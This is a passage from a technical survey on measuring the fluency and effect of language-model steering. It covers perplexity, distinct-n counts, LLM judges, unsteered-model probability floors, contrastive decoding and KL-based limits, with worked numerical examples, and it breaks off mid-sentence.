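The repetition rate is one minus distinct-n. When n is 1 and the units are whole words, distinct-n is the type-token ratio, which linguists use as a simple measure of vocabulary variety. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) multiplied distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 and scaled the product to 100.

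Three short texts about carrots show how these counts differ from perplexity. They come from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), which measured perplexity with an outside model, OLMo2-13B. The first text repeats "carrots are carrot" six times. The second is two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A. The third is the question "What is the sound of the carrot?" The two right-hand columns come from counting the words, ignoring capitalization.

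| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 4.29 | 0.17 (3 of 18) | 0.18 (3 of 17) |
| Plain sentences | 5.15 | 0.58 (14 of 24) | 0.91 (21 of 23) |
| Unusual question | 50.31 | 0.86 (6 of 7) | 1.00 (6 of 6) |

Perplexity ranks the loop first and the question last, at 1.46 and 3.92 nats per token. The question is grammatical, but it puts "carrot" where the scoring model gives it low probability, and it has too few other tokens to bring the average down. The loop's odd phrase is improbable only the first time, and the predictable repeats lower its average. Both word counts rank the loop last. On the combined score of Garcés Arias and colleagues, the loop gets 0.7 out of 100 and the question gets 100.

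Word counts have the opposite weakness, because they ignore grammar. The question's words in reverse order have the same type-token ratio and the same distinct-2. Longer passages also tend to have a lower type-token ratio because they have to reuse words such as "the" and "is", which is why the plain sentences score only 0.58. A fair comparison needs texts of equal length or a window of fixed size. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026), for instance, counts n-grams in windows of 128 tokens.

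Some steering studies set pass thresholds for these counts. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steers verb tense and aspect, sets limits of 25% for repeated single tokens, 30% for repeated pairs and 20% for repeated runs of four. It also reports how much steering changes perplexity. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which steers a model towards several human values in turn, checks the length of the steered comments, their repetition rate and the share of gibberish.

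Counts and perplexity can also be combined. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) divides the square of distinct-2 by the logarithm of perplexity, so a loop scores low because its distinct-2 is low, and random words score low because their perplexity is high. The carrot loop scores 0.02 and the question 0.26, so the formula ranks them correctly.

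The measures described so far score one text at a time, except for the entropy term in outside-model perplexity, which cannot be observed directly. They therefore cannot show that a steered model gives nearly the same answer to every prompt. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that a generator can do as well as possible on the usual pair of scores, perplexity and token entropy, by alternating between two good documents. Detecting this repetition requires comparing outputs, for example by measuring their average similarity.

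### LLM judges

An LLM judge scores text according to written instructions. It can recognise faults that no count detects, such as a wrong verb form, and can accept an unusual sentence despite its high perplexity. What it measures depends on the instructions. Macocco and colleagues told the judge to score fluency as 0 for incomprehensible or repetitive text, 1 for noticeable errors and 2 for nearly perfect text, and to disregard relevance and coherence. Well-written text on the wrong subject would therefore score 2, so a separate score has to measure whether the answer follows the prompt.

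Language model judges also have biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges at the time favoured the first of two answers and could prefer a longer answer that was no better. In one test, some judges wrongly preferred an answer padded with a repetitive list far more often than GPT-4 did. Weaker judges may therefore score repetitive steered text too highly. Scoring each text separately avoids the order effect but not the preference for length.

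### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Macocco and colleagues used such a judge to compare five ways of making a model write about a concept. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and Smollm3-3B. For each model, they tested a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The 60 concepts were ten categories, such as vegetables and sports, and five members of each.

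The steering methods were:

- contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-means method of Panickssery and colleagues
- inference-time intervention, which takes its vector from a linear classifier and adds it at the last token
- Linear AcT, which learns a linear map that moves activations from the range typical of other texts to the range typical of the target texts.

All three used 400 sentences about each concept as positive examples. Fine-tuning trained a small set of added weights on the same 400 sentences. For prompting, the researchers told the model that it specialised in the concept. For every combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from short requests such as "Tell a story". They sampled at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.6, which strictly truncates the steered distribution.

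The judge was OLMo2-32B. To check it, the researchers themselves scored 1,200 continuations without knowing which method had produced them. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Score | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injection | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
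| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

Scores match most often for fluency, but kappa is lower for fluency than for concept injection. Based on the counts, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.44 points for fluency and 0.96 for concept injection, so the same raw agreement is weaker evidence of reliability for fluency. Two human raters reached an average kappa of 0.82 on a shared set of 30 texts. The judge is therefore reliable enough to compare averages over many fluency scores, but less reliable for a single text.

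The low figure for instruction following comes from 176 cases where the judge gave 2 and the person gave 1, mostly because the model had elaborated on the request instead of carrying it out. For example, a model asked to explain a belief defined the word "belief", and the judge accepted this as an answer.

On the base models, steering that introduced the concept made the text much less fluent and the model less likely to follow the prompt. Much of the fluency loss came from repetition within a continuation. The strict top-p setting, which acts on the steered probabilities, did not prevent this repetition. Contrastive activation addition gave the best balance among the steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning both put more of the concept into the text and kept it more fluent.

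The instruction-tuned models barely responded to steering. Their concept scores were only slightly higher than the unsteered models' scores, and most continuations looked the same as unsteered ones. Their fluency was close to the maximum of 2 only because steering had changed so little. A high fluency score is therefore uninformative without a measure of the steering effect. Larger models were also harder to steer. Macocco and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each model, so stronger steering might have had more effect on the instruction-tuned versions, with an unknown loss of fluency.

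The order was reversed when the task was to remove a concept. The researchers gave the models prompts designed to bring out toxic language and used each method to suppress it. All the steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a clear margin. Steering had some effect on the instruction-tuned models here too. The judge's toxicity ratings agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.86 on 200 texts. Toxicity was the only concept tested for removal, and the prompting method was basic, so the result may not extend to other unwanted behaviour.

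The researchers also tested which measures that need less compute could replace the judge. They averaged each score within each of the 48 combinations of model and method, including unsteered models, and compared the rankings. The type-token ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with fluency, and perplexity had a rank correlation of 0. Perplexity was low for loops and high for the richer prose of the fine-tuned models, one of which, when asked to describe a sound, compared it to "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

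These correlations compare averages for whole methods, so they do not show that the type-token ratio can grade individual texts. The ratio also succeeds here because these methods fail by repeating the concept, so a constraint that prevented repetition but left other errors in place would score well. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio will remain sensitive enough for better steering methods.

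Measures of the steering effect that take little compute can also give loops higher scores than informative text. The similarity between a text and the name of the concept had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept score, but it was 0.60 for the carrot loop and 0.54 for the two informative sentences. A paper that reported only concept similarity and perplexity would rank the loop above the informative text on both.

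### Why more probable text is not always better

Low perplexity is a poor goal because the most probable text is not the best. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed that good text has roughly the average surprise of natural language. Measured with a model, this means that the text's total negative log-probability should be close to the entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts. Text is hard to follow when it is well above that level and dull when it is well below.

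They tested this on stories from GPT-2 and summaries from another model, BART, using seven decoding methods. For each method and task, five people rated each of 200 examples. Human-written stories and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated stories were often much more probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher ratings than texts outside it.

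More recent evidence supports this, although the effect is small. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), the quality of human-written continuations rose with their surprise under a model, with an average rank correlation of 0.07. On one story dataset, quality peaked at a middle level of surprise for 79% of the models. For questions with right answers, *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that log-probability helped to identify bad answers when it was below about −2.5 but added little above that. It concludes that probability works better as a minimum requirement than as something to maximise.

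Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, went further and derived a trade-off for models trained on human preferences. Such training uses a reward model that assigns a score r(y) to each text y. The ideal result is

q(y) = p(y) · exp(s · r(y)) / Z

where p is the model before preference training, s sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as the steering formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, with the reward in place of the token score and s in place of α. The trade-off follows in three steps:

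1. Taking logarithms gives ln q(y) = ln p(y) + s · r(y) − ln Z.
2. In a large sample from q, the average of ln q(y) is almost certainly close to a constant, namely minus the entropy of q.
3. The average of ln p(y) plus s times the average reward must therefore also be close to a constant, so when one rises the other falls.

Tan and colleagues checked this with a preference-trained version of Llama 2 7B, using 25 combinations of temperature and truncation. Among individual answers, probability under p and reward had a rank correlation of 0.38. Among the averages of large samples, the correlation was −0.93. Higher temperatures lowered the average probability and raised the average reward. Whether more probable text appears better therefore depends on whether one compares single answers or decoding settings.

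One can write any steered distribution q in the same form by treating ln(q/p) as the reward, but that reward is high for whatever the steering promotes, which at a high coefficient may be a single repeated word. The derivation explains why steering harder tends to make text less probable under p, but it does not imply that the less probable text is better. The reward in the experiment was a model's score for helpfulness, not a human rating.

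### When the constraint and the measure use the same probabilities

Perplexity is most misleading when the steering method uses the unsteered model's probabilities. If a decoder forbids every token whose probability under the unsteered model p is below ε, no token can add more than ln(1/ε) to the average negative log-probability, so perplexity under p cannot exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 100, whatever the text is like. Likewise, if a rule prevents steering from making any token more than c times as probable, KL(q‖p), where q is the steered distribution, cannot exceed ln c, which is 1.1 nats for c = 3. Reporting values within these limits confirms that the code works but does not show that the text is fluent.

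In the weather example at α = 4, excluding tokens with less than 10% of the top token's unsteered probability reduces the next token's perplexity under p from 80 to 11. This improves the text because it removes "joy". But if the fourth token had been "crisp", with the same probabilities as "joy", perplexity would have fallen by the same amount even though the text would have lost a good word for weather.

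People often choose words to which language models assign low probability. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran five open models over human-written books, news and encyclopedia articles and counted how many of the writers' tokens standard truncation sampling would have excluded. Top-k with k = 10 excluded 18% and top-p at 0.9 excluded 8%. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, the excluded tokens were disproportionately content words. Removing such tokens always makes text score better under the model that defined the cut-off.

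Measuring perplexity with an outside model reduces the circularity but does not remove it, because language models learn from similar text and assign low probability to similar things. When Garcés Arias and colleagues changed the model that measured predictability, the rank correlation between any two models' scores was at least 0.88. Some of the problem may extend to LLM judges. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, whether or not the judge had generated the text. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which has a judge compare answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. A judge is therefore a more independent check than a second perplexity score.

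It is safest to combine measures that fail in different ways. Counts of distinct n-grams over windows of equal length detect loops without using any model's probabilities. Perplexity under an outside model can detect random or ungrammatical text if researchers compare it with the perplexity of unsteered answers to the same prompts and treat a large change in either direction as a warning. A judge from a different model family can score fluency and instruction following separately, and human ratings of a sample of steered texts can be used to check its scores. Average similarity between answers detects when the answers are good individually but all alike. The steering effect needs its own score because steering that has no effect leaves the output as fluent as before.

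Perplexity under p and KL(q‖p) still belong in the results because they measure how closely the constraint kept the steered model to the unsteered one. Running the constrained decoder at α = 0 also helps. If perplexity under p improves in that run too, that part of the gain comes from truncation and would appear even if the constraint did nothing to repair steered text.

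## Minimum-probability rules set by the unsteered model

A token-probability floor stops a steered model from writing any token whose probability under the unsteered model is too low. It needs no training, only the unsteered model's next-token distribution p. In the weather example, a floor at 10% of the top token's probability removed "joy" at every steering strength. The floor can also remove the words that express the target behaviour, and a high enough floor cancels steering altogether.

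### How the floor works at each step

Ordinary truncation of a steered model uses the steered probabilities, which is why min-p kept "joy" and discarded "cold" at α = 4. A floor set by the unsteered model uses p to decide which tokens are allowed and the steered distribution q to choose among them:

1. Run the unsteered model on the prompt and the text so far to get p.
2. Run the steered model on exactly the same tokens to get q.
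3. Delete every token whose probability under p is below the floor.
4. Add up the steered probabilities of the remaining tokens. Call this total Z, and divide each remaining token's steered probability by it.
5. Sample a token, append it to both copies of the text and go back to step 1, stopping at the end-of-text token.

The distribution used for sampling is therefore

q′(x) = q(x) / Z if p(x) is at or above the floor, and 0 otherwise.

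The unsteered model computes p from text that the steered model has written, so p describes what would normally follow that text, however odd the text already is.

The main drawback is that the model has to run a second time for each token. *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a method with the same structure, which runs one model under two different prompts and appends each chosen token to both contexts. The method took 1.65 to 1.79 times as long per token as normal decoding on three Llama models. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also compares two prompts at each step and reports about twice the computation.

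Activation steering could take somewhat less compute than two full runs. If the vector is added at layer 20 of a 40-layer model, the first 20 layers do the same calculations in both runs, so a program could run them once and repeat only the rest. Steering that changes only the logits needs no second run, because a single run gives p before the change and q after it.

### Absolute floors, relative floors and top-k masks

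An absolute floor ε is a fixed probability. A relative floor β is a fraction of the top token's probability, as in min-p but measured on p. A top-k mask keeps the k most probable tokens under p. Two invented contexts illustrate how these rules differ. In the confident context, one token has a probability of 95%, another has 3%, and 100 others have 0.02% each. In the uncertain context, 50 tokens have 1.8% each and 1,000 others have 0.01% each.

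| Rule | Tokens kept, confident context | Tokens kept, uncertain context |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 2 | 50 |
| ε = 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 1 | 50 |
| Top-100 | 100 | 100 |

An absolute floor can exclude every token when the model has many good options. The decoder then needs a fallback, such as taking the most probable token, which leaves no choice where the model had the most options. A relative floor always keeps at least the top token.

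In the confident context, β = 0.1 removes even the token with 3%, so steering has no influence there. This is useful when the model is finishing a word or a fixed phrase, but it is a serious restriction when the confident token determines how the whole answer will go. If a model gives 99.9% to the first word of a refusal, a relative floor of 0.1 prevents any steering vector from changing that word. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, steering only the prompt and the first three tokens was enough to change many complete answers.

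The top-100 mask has the opposite problem. It lets through 98 tokens with a probability of only 0.02% each. If steering adds 8.5 to the logit of one of these tokens, that token becomes as likely as the top one. A top-k mask therefore gives the least protection where the unsteered model is most certain.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, made β itself depend on the context. Their rule is

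β = β₀ + μ · (1 − entropy of p / ln(vocabulary size))

where β₀ is the lowest value and μ sets how far β can rise. The floor is strictest when the model is certain. Because the formula divides by the largest possible entropy, most ordinary contexts count as fairly certain. With 50,000 tokens and both settings at 0.1, a context with an entropy of about 1.1 nats gets β ≈ 0.19, close to the maximum of 0.2.

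### What each threshold costs in steering effect

Suppose a review begins "The concert was" and the unsteered model gives five possible next words these probabilities: "long" 0.60, "loud" 0.25, "great" 0.10, "superb" 0.04 and "sublime" 0.01. The last three express enthusiasm, the target behaviour, and have a total probability of 0.15. Steering adds 0, 0, α, 2α and 3α to the five log-probabilities, so the rarest word gets the largest boost.

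| Floor | Enthusiastic words kept | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 2 | Perplexity under p at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | great, superb, sublime | 0.47 | 0.89 | 36 |
| ε = 0.02 | great, superb | 0.40 | 0.77 | 12 |
| β = 0.1 | great | 0.24 | 0.47 | 4.4 |
| β = 0.2 | none | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

At α = 2, steering without a floor raises the enthusiastic share by 0.74. The absolute floor preserves 84% of that increase, and the floor with β = 0.1 preserves 43%. At α = 1 they preserve 77% and 28%, so the floors remove a larger proportion of the effect when steering is weaker. With β = 0.2 the threshold is 0.12, just above the probability of "great", so steering cannot produce an enthusiastic word at any coefficient. The variable floor of Zhao and colleagues, with the settings above, would have the same result here.

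When every deleted token expresses the target, the new share follows from the old one:

new share = (old share − D) / (1 − D)

where D is the steered probability of the deleted tokens. At α = 2, "sublime" has 0.52 of the steered probability, and (0.89 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) gives 0.77.

Stronger steering can make up for some of the loss. With ε = 0.02, raising α from 2 to about 2.5 brings the share back to 0.89. With β = 0.1, α must rise to about 4.2, and all the enthusiasm comes from one word.

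For the same share, adding a floor can give lower perplexity than reducing the coefficient. Steering at α = 1 with no floor and at α = 2 with β = 0.1 both give a share of about 0.47, but perplexity under p is 7.0 without the floor and 4.4 with it. The floor shifts the enthusiasm to the most plausible word, which makes the output less varied. Because p also sets the floor, the lower perplexity does not show that the text reads better.

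The outcome depends heavily on how probable the target words are under p. If "great" had a probability of 0.13, it would pass the threshold at β = 0.2 and could dominate at a high coefficient. A threshold that works for one behaviour may therefore remove another almost entirely, especially one that the unsteered model rarely shows.

### From contrastive decoding to style control

The relative floor comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, who wanted better text from an ordinary model and were not trying to change its behaviour. They compared a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" one from the same family, such as versions of OPT with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Repetition and topic drift are more common in small models, so the method looks for text that maximises

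ln p(expert) − ln p(amateur)

Scoring tokens only by the difference between the expert's and the amateur's log-probabilities is unreliable, because it ignores how probable a token is to begin with. In one example from Li and colleagues, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio was so large that the token had the highest score in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues excluded such tokens by considering only those to which the expert gave at least 10% of the probability of its most likely token.

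The floor also corrects the opposite error, in which a good token scores too low. After the word fragment "unic", both models assigned about 99% probability to the fragment that completes "unicorn". Its score, the difference between the two log-probabilities, was therefore only 0.0006, lower than the scores of bad tokens. With the floor, the right fragment was the only token left. The researchers used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, so they selected high-scoring text from the tokens that passed the floor instead of sampling from those tokens.

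According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method, DExperts (2021), adjusted only the tokens that passed the base model's filter. It based the adjustment on two extra models, one trained on text with the desired quality and the other on text without it.

Bi and colleagues turned the contrast into a general steering method. They give one model a positive prompt that asks for a behaviour and a negative prompt that discourages it. Each token's score is its log-probability under the positive prompt minus half its log-probability under the negative one. They also use a relative floor, but measure it under the positive prompt, so a token that is improbable in the unsteered model can pass if the positive prompt makes it likely. The floor removes artefacts of the subtraction but does not keep the output close to p.

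Their experiment with the floor on and off shows how much it can matter. They asked four models questions alongside a passage containing a false answer, and counted how often the output contained either that answer or the one learned in training. An output with neither was probably irrelevant or broken.

| Model | Normal decoding | Contrast without floor | Contrast with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.9% | 30.7% | 77.8% |
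| Llama 3 8B | 83.7% | 53.8% | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.4% | 49.9% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.8% | 62.4% | 89.8% |

This is strong evidence that the floor kept the answers usable. It does not show how much the floor weakened the steering effect, because either answer counted as a success.

The result probably overstates what a floor would add to activation steering, because the scoring formulas treat ordinary words differently. The table shows what happens to a token with the same probability, p, under both distributions being compared.

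| Method | Weights on the two log-probabilities | Score where the two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| Bi and colleagues | 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 · ln p |
| Dong and colleagues | 1 + α and −α | ln p |

A score of zero gives no information about how probable the token was, so contrastive decoding depends on its minimum-probability floor. Halving the log-probability has the same effect on sampling as a temperature of 2, which makes improbable tokens much more common. Dong and colleagues' formula leaves such tokens unchanged, as does Taimeskhanov and colleagues' steering formula for any token whose score M is zero.

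Dong and colleagues' formula, which has no floor, worked at moderate strength. It amplifies the difference between a custom system prompt, such as a persona, and a default one. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, strict accuracy improved in all five models at strength α = 1. At α = 2 it fell below its unamplified level in four of them, although the models' answers continued to move towards the requested personas. The researchers suspect that the stronger setting disrupted coherent writing. Moderate steering may thus need no floor, but these results give little evidence of how well a floor would work at the higher strength.

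A minimum-probability rule based on the steered model's probabilities does not guarantee fluency either. In Bi and colleagues' safety tests, the share of attacks that Llama 3 8B resisted rose from 12% to 95%, but its n-gram fluency score fell from 7.46 to 5.95. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern. On Llama 2 7B, however, resistance rose from 41% to 97% and the fluency score improved slightly.

### A mask that limits promotion

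An and colleagues' SWAI method controls reading level, politeness and toxicity with a top-k mask. It uses word counts from labelled texts to score each token by how typical it is of the target style. At each step, it takes the 100 most probable tokens under the unsteered model and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest style scores.

Tokens outside the top 100 keep their original logits, so the mask limits which tokens the method may promote, not which ones the decoder may sample. The experiments limited sampling separately, with ordinary top-p truncation at 0.95. In the concert example, promoting only the three most probable words at α = 2 gives enthusiasm a share of 0.48, against 0.47 when the floor deletes the other two. When the method can promote only the top two words, the share stays at 0.15 instead of falling to zero. This kind of mask cannot suppress a behaviour that the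 unsteered model already shows through rare words, but it also prevents steering from strengthening the behaviour through those words.

When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles at three reading levels, GPT-4o classified 84.5% of the outputs as the intended level with SWAI and 37.1% with a prompt alone. Three human readers agreed with the intended level less often, 63% to 78% of the time depending on the level. SWAI lowered perplexity from 12.0 to 8.9 on this test but raised it from 18.6 to 25.9 on the politeness test.

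The mask did not prevent excessive steering. Accuracy on reading level was 64.7% with a bonus of 1.0, peaked at 1.5, and declined at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the decline to tokens within the top 100 that are typical of the style but fit the context poorly. They kept the mask at 100 throughout, so the test does not show how much a stricter mask would reduce accuracy.

SWAI also differs from a steering vector in that it gives every promoted token the same bonus, so these tokens keep their relative probabilities under p even when the bonus is very large. A steering vector boosts tokens by different amounts, and those with the largest boost eventually get most of the probability. The gradual decline in SWAI's accuracy is therefore not good evidence that a top-100 mask would make activation steering equally safe.

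### The missing experiment

None of these methods steers a language model's activations and then uses the unsteered model's probabilities to limit which tokens can be chosen. A limited search found no published experiment that does this, so this report has no measurements of how much steering effect is lost at each ε or β. The concert example shows how to calculate the loss but doesn't indicate its typical size.

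Researchers who steer activations tend to rely on other safeguards. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), for instance, rescales the steered activation to its original length, limits how active the steered feature can be and penalizes repetition. The paper includes the penalty because steering can suppress the most probable continuations and leave the model falling back on repeated sequences.

A useful experiment would vary the coefficient and the threshold together, since either can reduce the steering effect. It would also need a control run with the floor at α = 0.

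### Is the floor responsible for the improvement?

Research on contrastive decoding shows the risk of leaving out that control. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method's reported gains came from the contrast or from the minimum-probability floor used with it. The study covered models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. The contrastive methods take the model's normal predictions and subtract those it makes from a degraded input, which is meant to remove the false objects.

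The researchers generated descriptions of 500 photographs with three models. They tested two full contrastive methods and a version that kept the relative floor at 0.1 but had no contrast. The first contrastive method adds noise to the image, and the second keeps only the least informative parts of it. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the photograph.

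| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with noisy image, plus floor | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with uninformative parts, plus floor | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Floor only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding produced the fewest errors on every model. The floor alone achieved 54% of greedy decoding's improvement on LLaVA and more than 90% on Qwen and InternVL. It also produced fewer errors than the full contrastive methods, which use the same floor, in five of six comparisons. Adding the contrast increased errors on Qwen and InternVL.

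Bendre and colleagues also measured how similar the floor-only answers were to greedy ones on a separate set of 60 questions. The similarity rose steadily with β, while similarity to plain samples stayed flat. Even at β = 0.1, the answers shared more of their vocabulary with greedy output than with plain samples. This is expected because raising β removes alternatives until only the top token remains.

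The contrast also raised the scores of false objects more often than it lowered them, for every method and model. When the researchers replaced it with random noise of similar size on LLaVA, the error rate was 51.4% for noise matched to the first method and 51.5% for noise matched to the second, compared with 53.4% for the floor alone. Noise has no obvious reason to do better than the floor alone, so differences of about two points may be due to chance, including in the one case where a contrastive method beat the floor.

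The evidence that the floor explains the gains is weaker on a broader test of answer quality scored by an LLM judge. On that test, the floor achieved 69% of greedy decoding's improvement on Qwen, but only 27% on InternVL and 10% on LLaVA. The main test also favours cautious text, because a description that keeps to the most likely words mentions fewer unusual objects.

These findings are compatible with the original results of Li and colleagues, who asked for fluent continuations of stories, news and encyclopedia articles. Greedy decoding was highly repetitive on those tasks, and contrastive decoding scored better on both coherence and similarity to human text. In steering, a floor that makes output more coherent or accurate may do so simply by moving it towards the unsteered model's greedy output. That movement also weakens the steering effect, and at β = 1 the steered model writes exactly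 what the unsteered model would write under greedy decoding.

### What a token floor lets through

A floor applies to one token at a time, so it hardly limits the probability of a whole text. With ε = 0.01, a text of 100 tokens could have a probability as low as 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Ordinary text of the same length with a perplexity of 10 would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is 10¹⁰⁰ times higher.

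A relative floor has the same weakness. With β = 0.1, each token can be ten times less probable than the best alternative, and over 100 tokens these factors also multiply to 10¹⁰⁰. This is a practical risk because steering favours the same kind of token at every step. In the concert example with ε = 0.02 and α = 2, steering raises the probability of "superb" from 4% to 58%. A single "superb" is unremarkable, but a review would be unusual if it used a word like that at every opportunity. The floor doesn't limit how much steering can raise the probability of an allowed token. Limiting that would require a cap on the ratio between q and p or a penalty on their KL divergence.

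The floor also rejects a good deal of normal text. If 1% of the unsteered model's probability lies below the floor at each step, 63% of ordinary 100-token samples will contain at least one forbidden token (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In the concert example, the floor of 0.02 removes exactly 1%. With β = 0.1, the floor removes 5%, and if every step were like the one in the example, more than 99% of ordinary 100-token samples would contain a forbidden token.

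A floor can therefore reject text that is entirely typical of the unsteered model and accept text that the model would almost never write. This matters most to researchers looking for rare behaviour, because a floor can hide answers that the unsteered model would occasionally give, which also distorts any estimate of their frequency.

These rules are also weak against repetition loops, because the unsteered model assigns a high probability to the repeated text once a loop has started. In the weather example, β = 0.1 removes "joy" but allows "glorious", whose unsteered probability is 7.8% against a threshold of 5.7%. If each earlier use of a word again adds 1 to its logit, every use of "glorious" raises its unsteered probability further above the threshold, so the rule continues to allow it.

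| Earlier uses of "glorious" | Unsteered | Steered at α = 2, no floor | Steered at α = 2, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 47.4% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 18.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| 5 | 92.6% | 99.3% | 100% |

The floor makes the loop slightly worse throughout, since deleting other words leaves more probability for "glorious". After five uses, it makes the loop permanent, because the unsteered model then gives every other word less than 10% of the probability it gives "glorious", and the floor deletes them all. In a real model, the deleted tokens could include the one that ends the text.

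An absolute floor is less likely to rule out every word that would end the loop, because its threshold does not rise with the model's confidence. At ε = 0.01, "cold" and "mild" would still be available after five uses, though the steered model would rarely choose them. Neither type of floor detects repetition, so a decoder needs a separate rule for it.

### Masking tokens is not the same as filtering texts

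Floor-constrained sampling gives a different result from generating many complete steered texts and discarding those that break the rule. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference for rules of any kind. Filtering complete texts preserves the relative probabilities of those that remain, but masking token by token changes them, because the decoder rescales the probabilities at each step without accounting for how hard the rule will be to satisfy later.

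Suppose a steered model starts a two-token text with A or B, each with a probability of 50%, and the minimum-probability rule allows both. Under the steered model, the tokens allowed next have a total probability of 99% after A but only 20% after B.

| Method | Texts starting with A | Texts starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask each token | 50% | 50% |
| Filter complete texts | 83% | 17% |

With filtering, 49.5% of all samples start with A and survive, while 10% start with B and survive, which gives the shares in the second row. With masking, the decoder picks B in half the cases, and only then are most of the continuations ruled out, so it must pick from the few that remain.

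At each step, Z is the total steered probability of the allowed tokens. Masking gives each allowed text its steered probability divided by the product of the Z values at its steps, whereas filtering divides the steered probability of every allowed text by the same number. Masking therefore produces too many texts that pass through steps with a low Z. In steering, these are the steps where q and p differ most, so masked samples contain too many texts in which the floor overrode the steering vector.

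Lipkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has obeyed the rule so far but has no good way to continue. A relative floor is less likely to cause such dead ends, because the unsteered model's top token always remains available. It is more likely to make a sentence that began in the steered style switch abruptly to what the unsteered model would have written.

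Z also measures how strongly the floor interferes with steering, since the KL divergence from the masked distribution to the steered one is −ln Z. In the concert example at α = 2, Z is 0.48 (0.73 nats) with ε = 0.02 and 0.20 (1.59 nats) with β = 0.1. A low average Z means that the decoder is discarding most of what steering adds, and the run may need a lower coefficient or a lower floor.

Recording Z makes it possible to correct the distortion with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that develops several texts in parallel:

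1. Extend each partial text by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the text's weight by that step's Z.
3. From time to time, copy texts with high weights and drop those with low weights.

The weighted texts approximate the result of filtering more closely as their number grows. Lipkin and colleagues also developed a way to sample without checking the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, and to estimate Z from the tokens it rejects. This helps when a rule is slow to check, such as whether a database query is valid. It helps little with a probability floor because one run of the unsteered model gives every token's probability. The steered and unsteered runs that each parallel text needs take more computation than checking tokens against the floor.

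Like the floor, the correction does not detect loops. In the weather example at α = 4 with β = 0.1, Z is 0.52 before any repetition because the floor removes "joy". After five uses of "glorious", Z is 0.99 because both models now give the same word a high probability. Sequential Monte Carlo would give the looping text more weight at each step and copy it in preference to a varied one. A researcher who applies the correction should therefore exclude repetitive texts before using the weights to choose which ones to copy.

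## Limits on the distance between steered and unsteered predictions

Another way to keep steered output fluent is to limit how far the steered distribution moves from the unsteered one. A decoder or a training procedure can do this by penalizing KL divergence, mixing the two distributions, or capping how much more probable any token may become. These methods keep every token available, unlike a token-probability floor, which excludes some tokens but does not limit how much steering can raise the probability of the rest.

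### The best result under a KL penalty

Suppose each token x has a score s(x) for how strongly it shows the target behaviour. The aim is to find the distribution q that maximises

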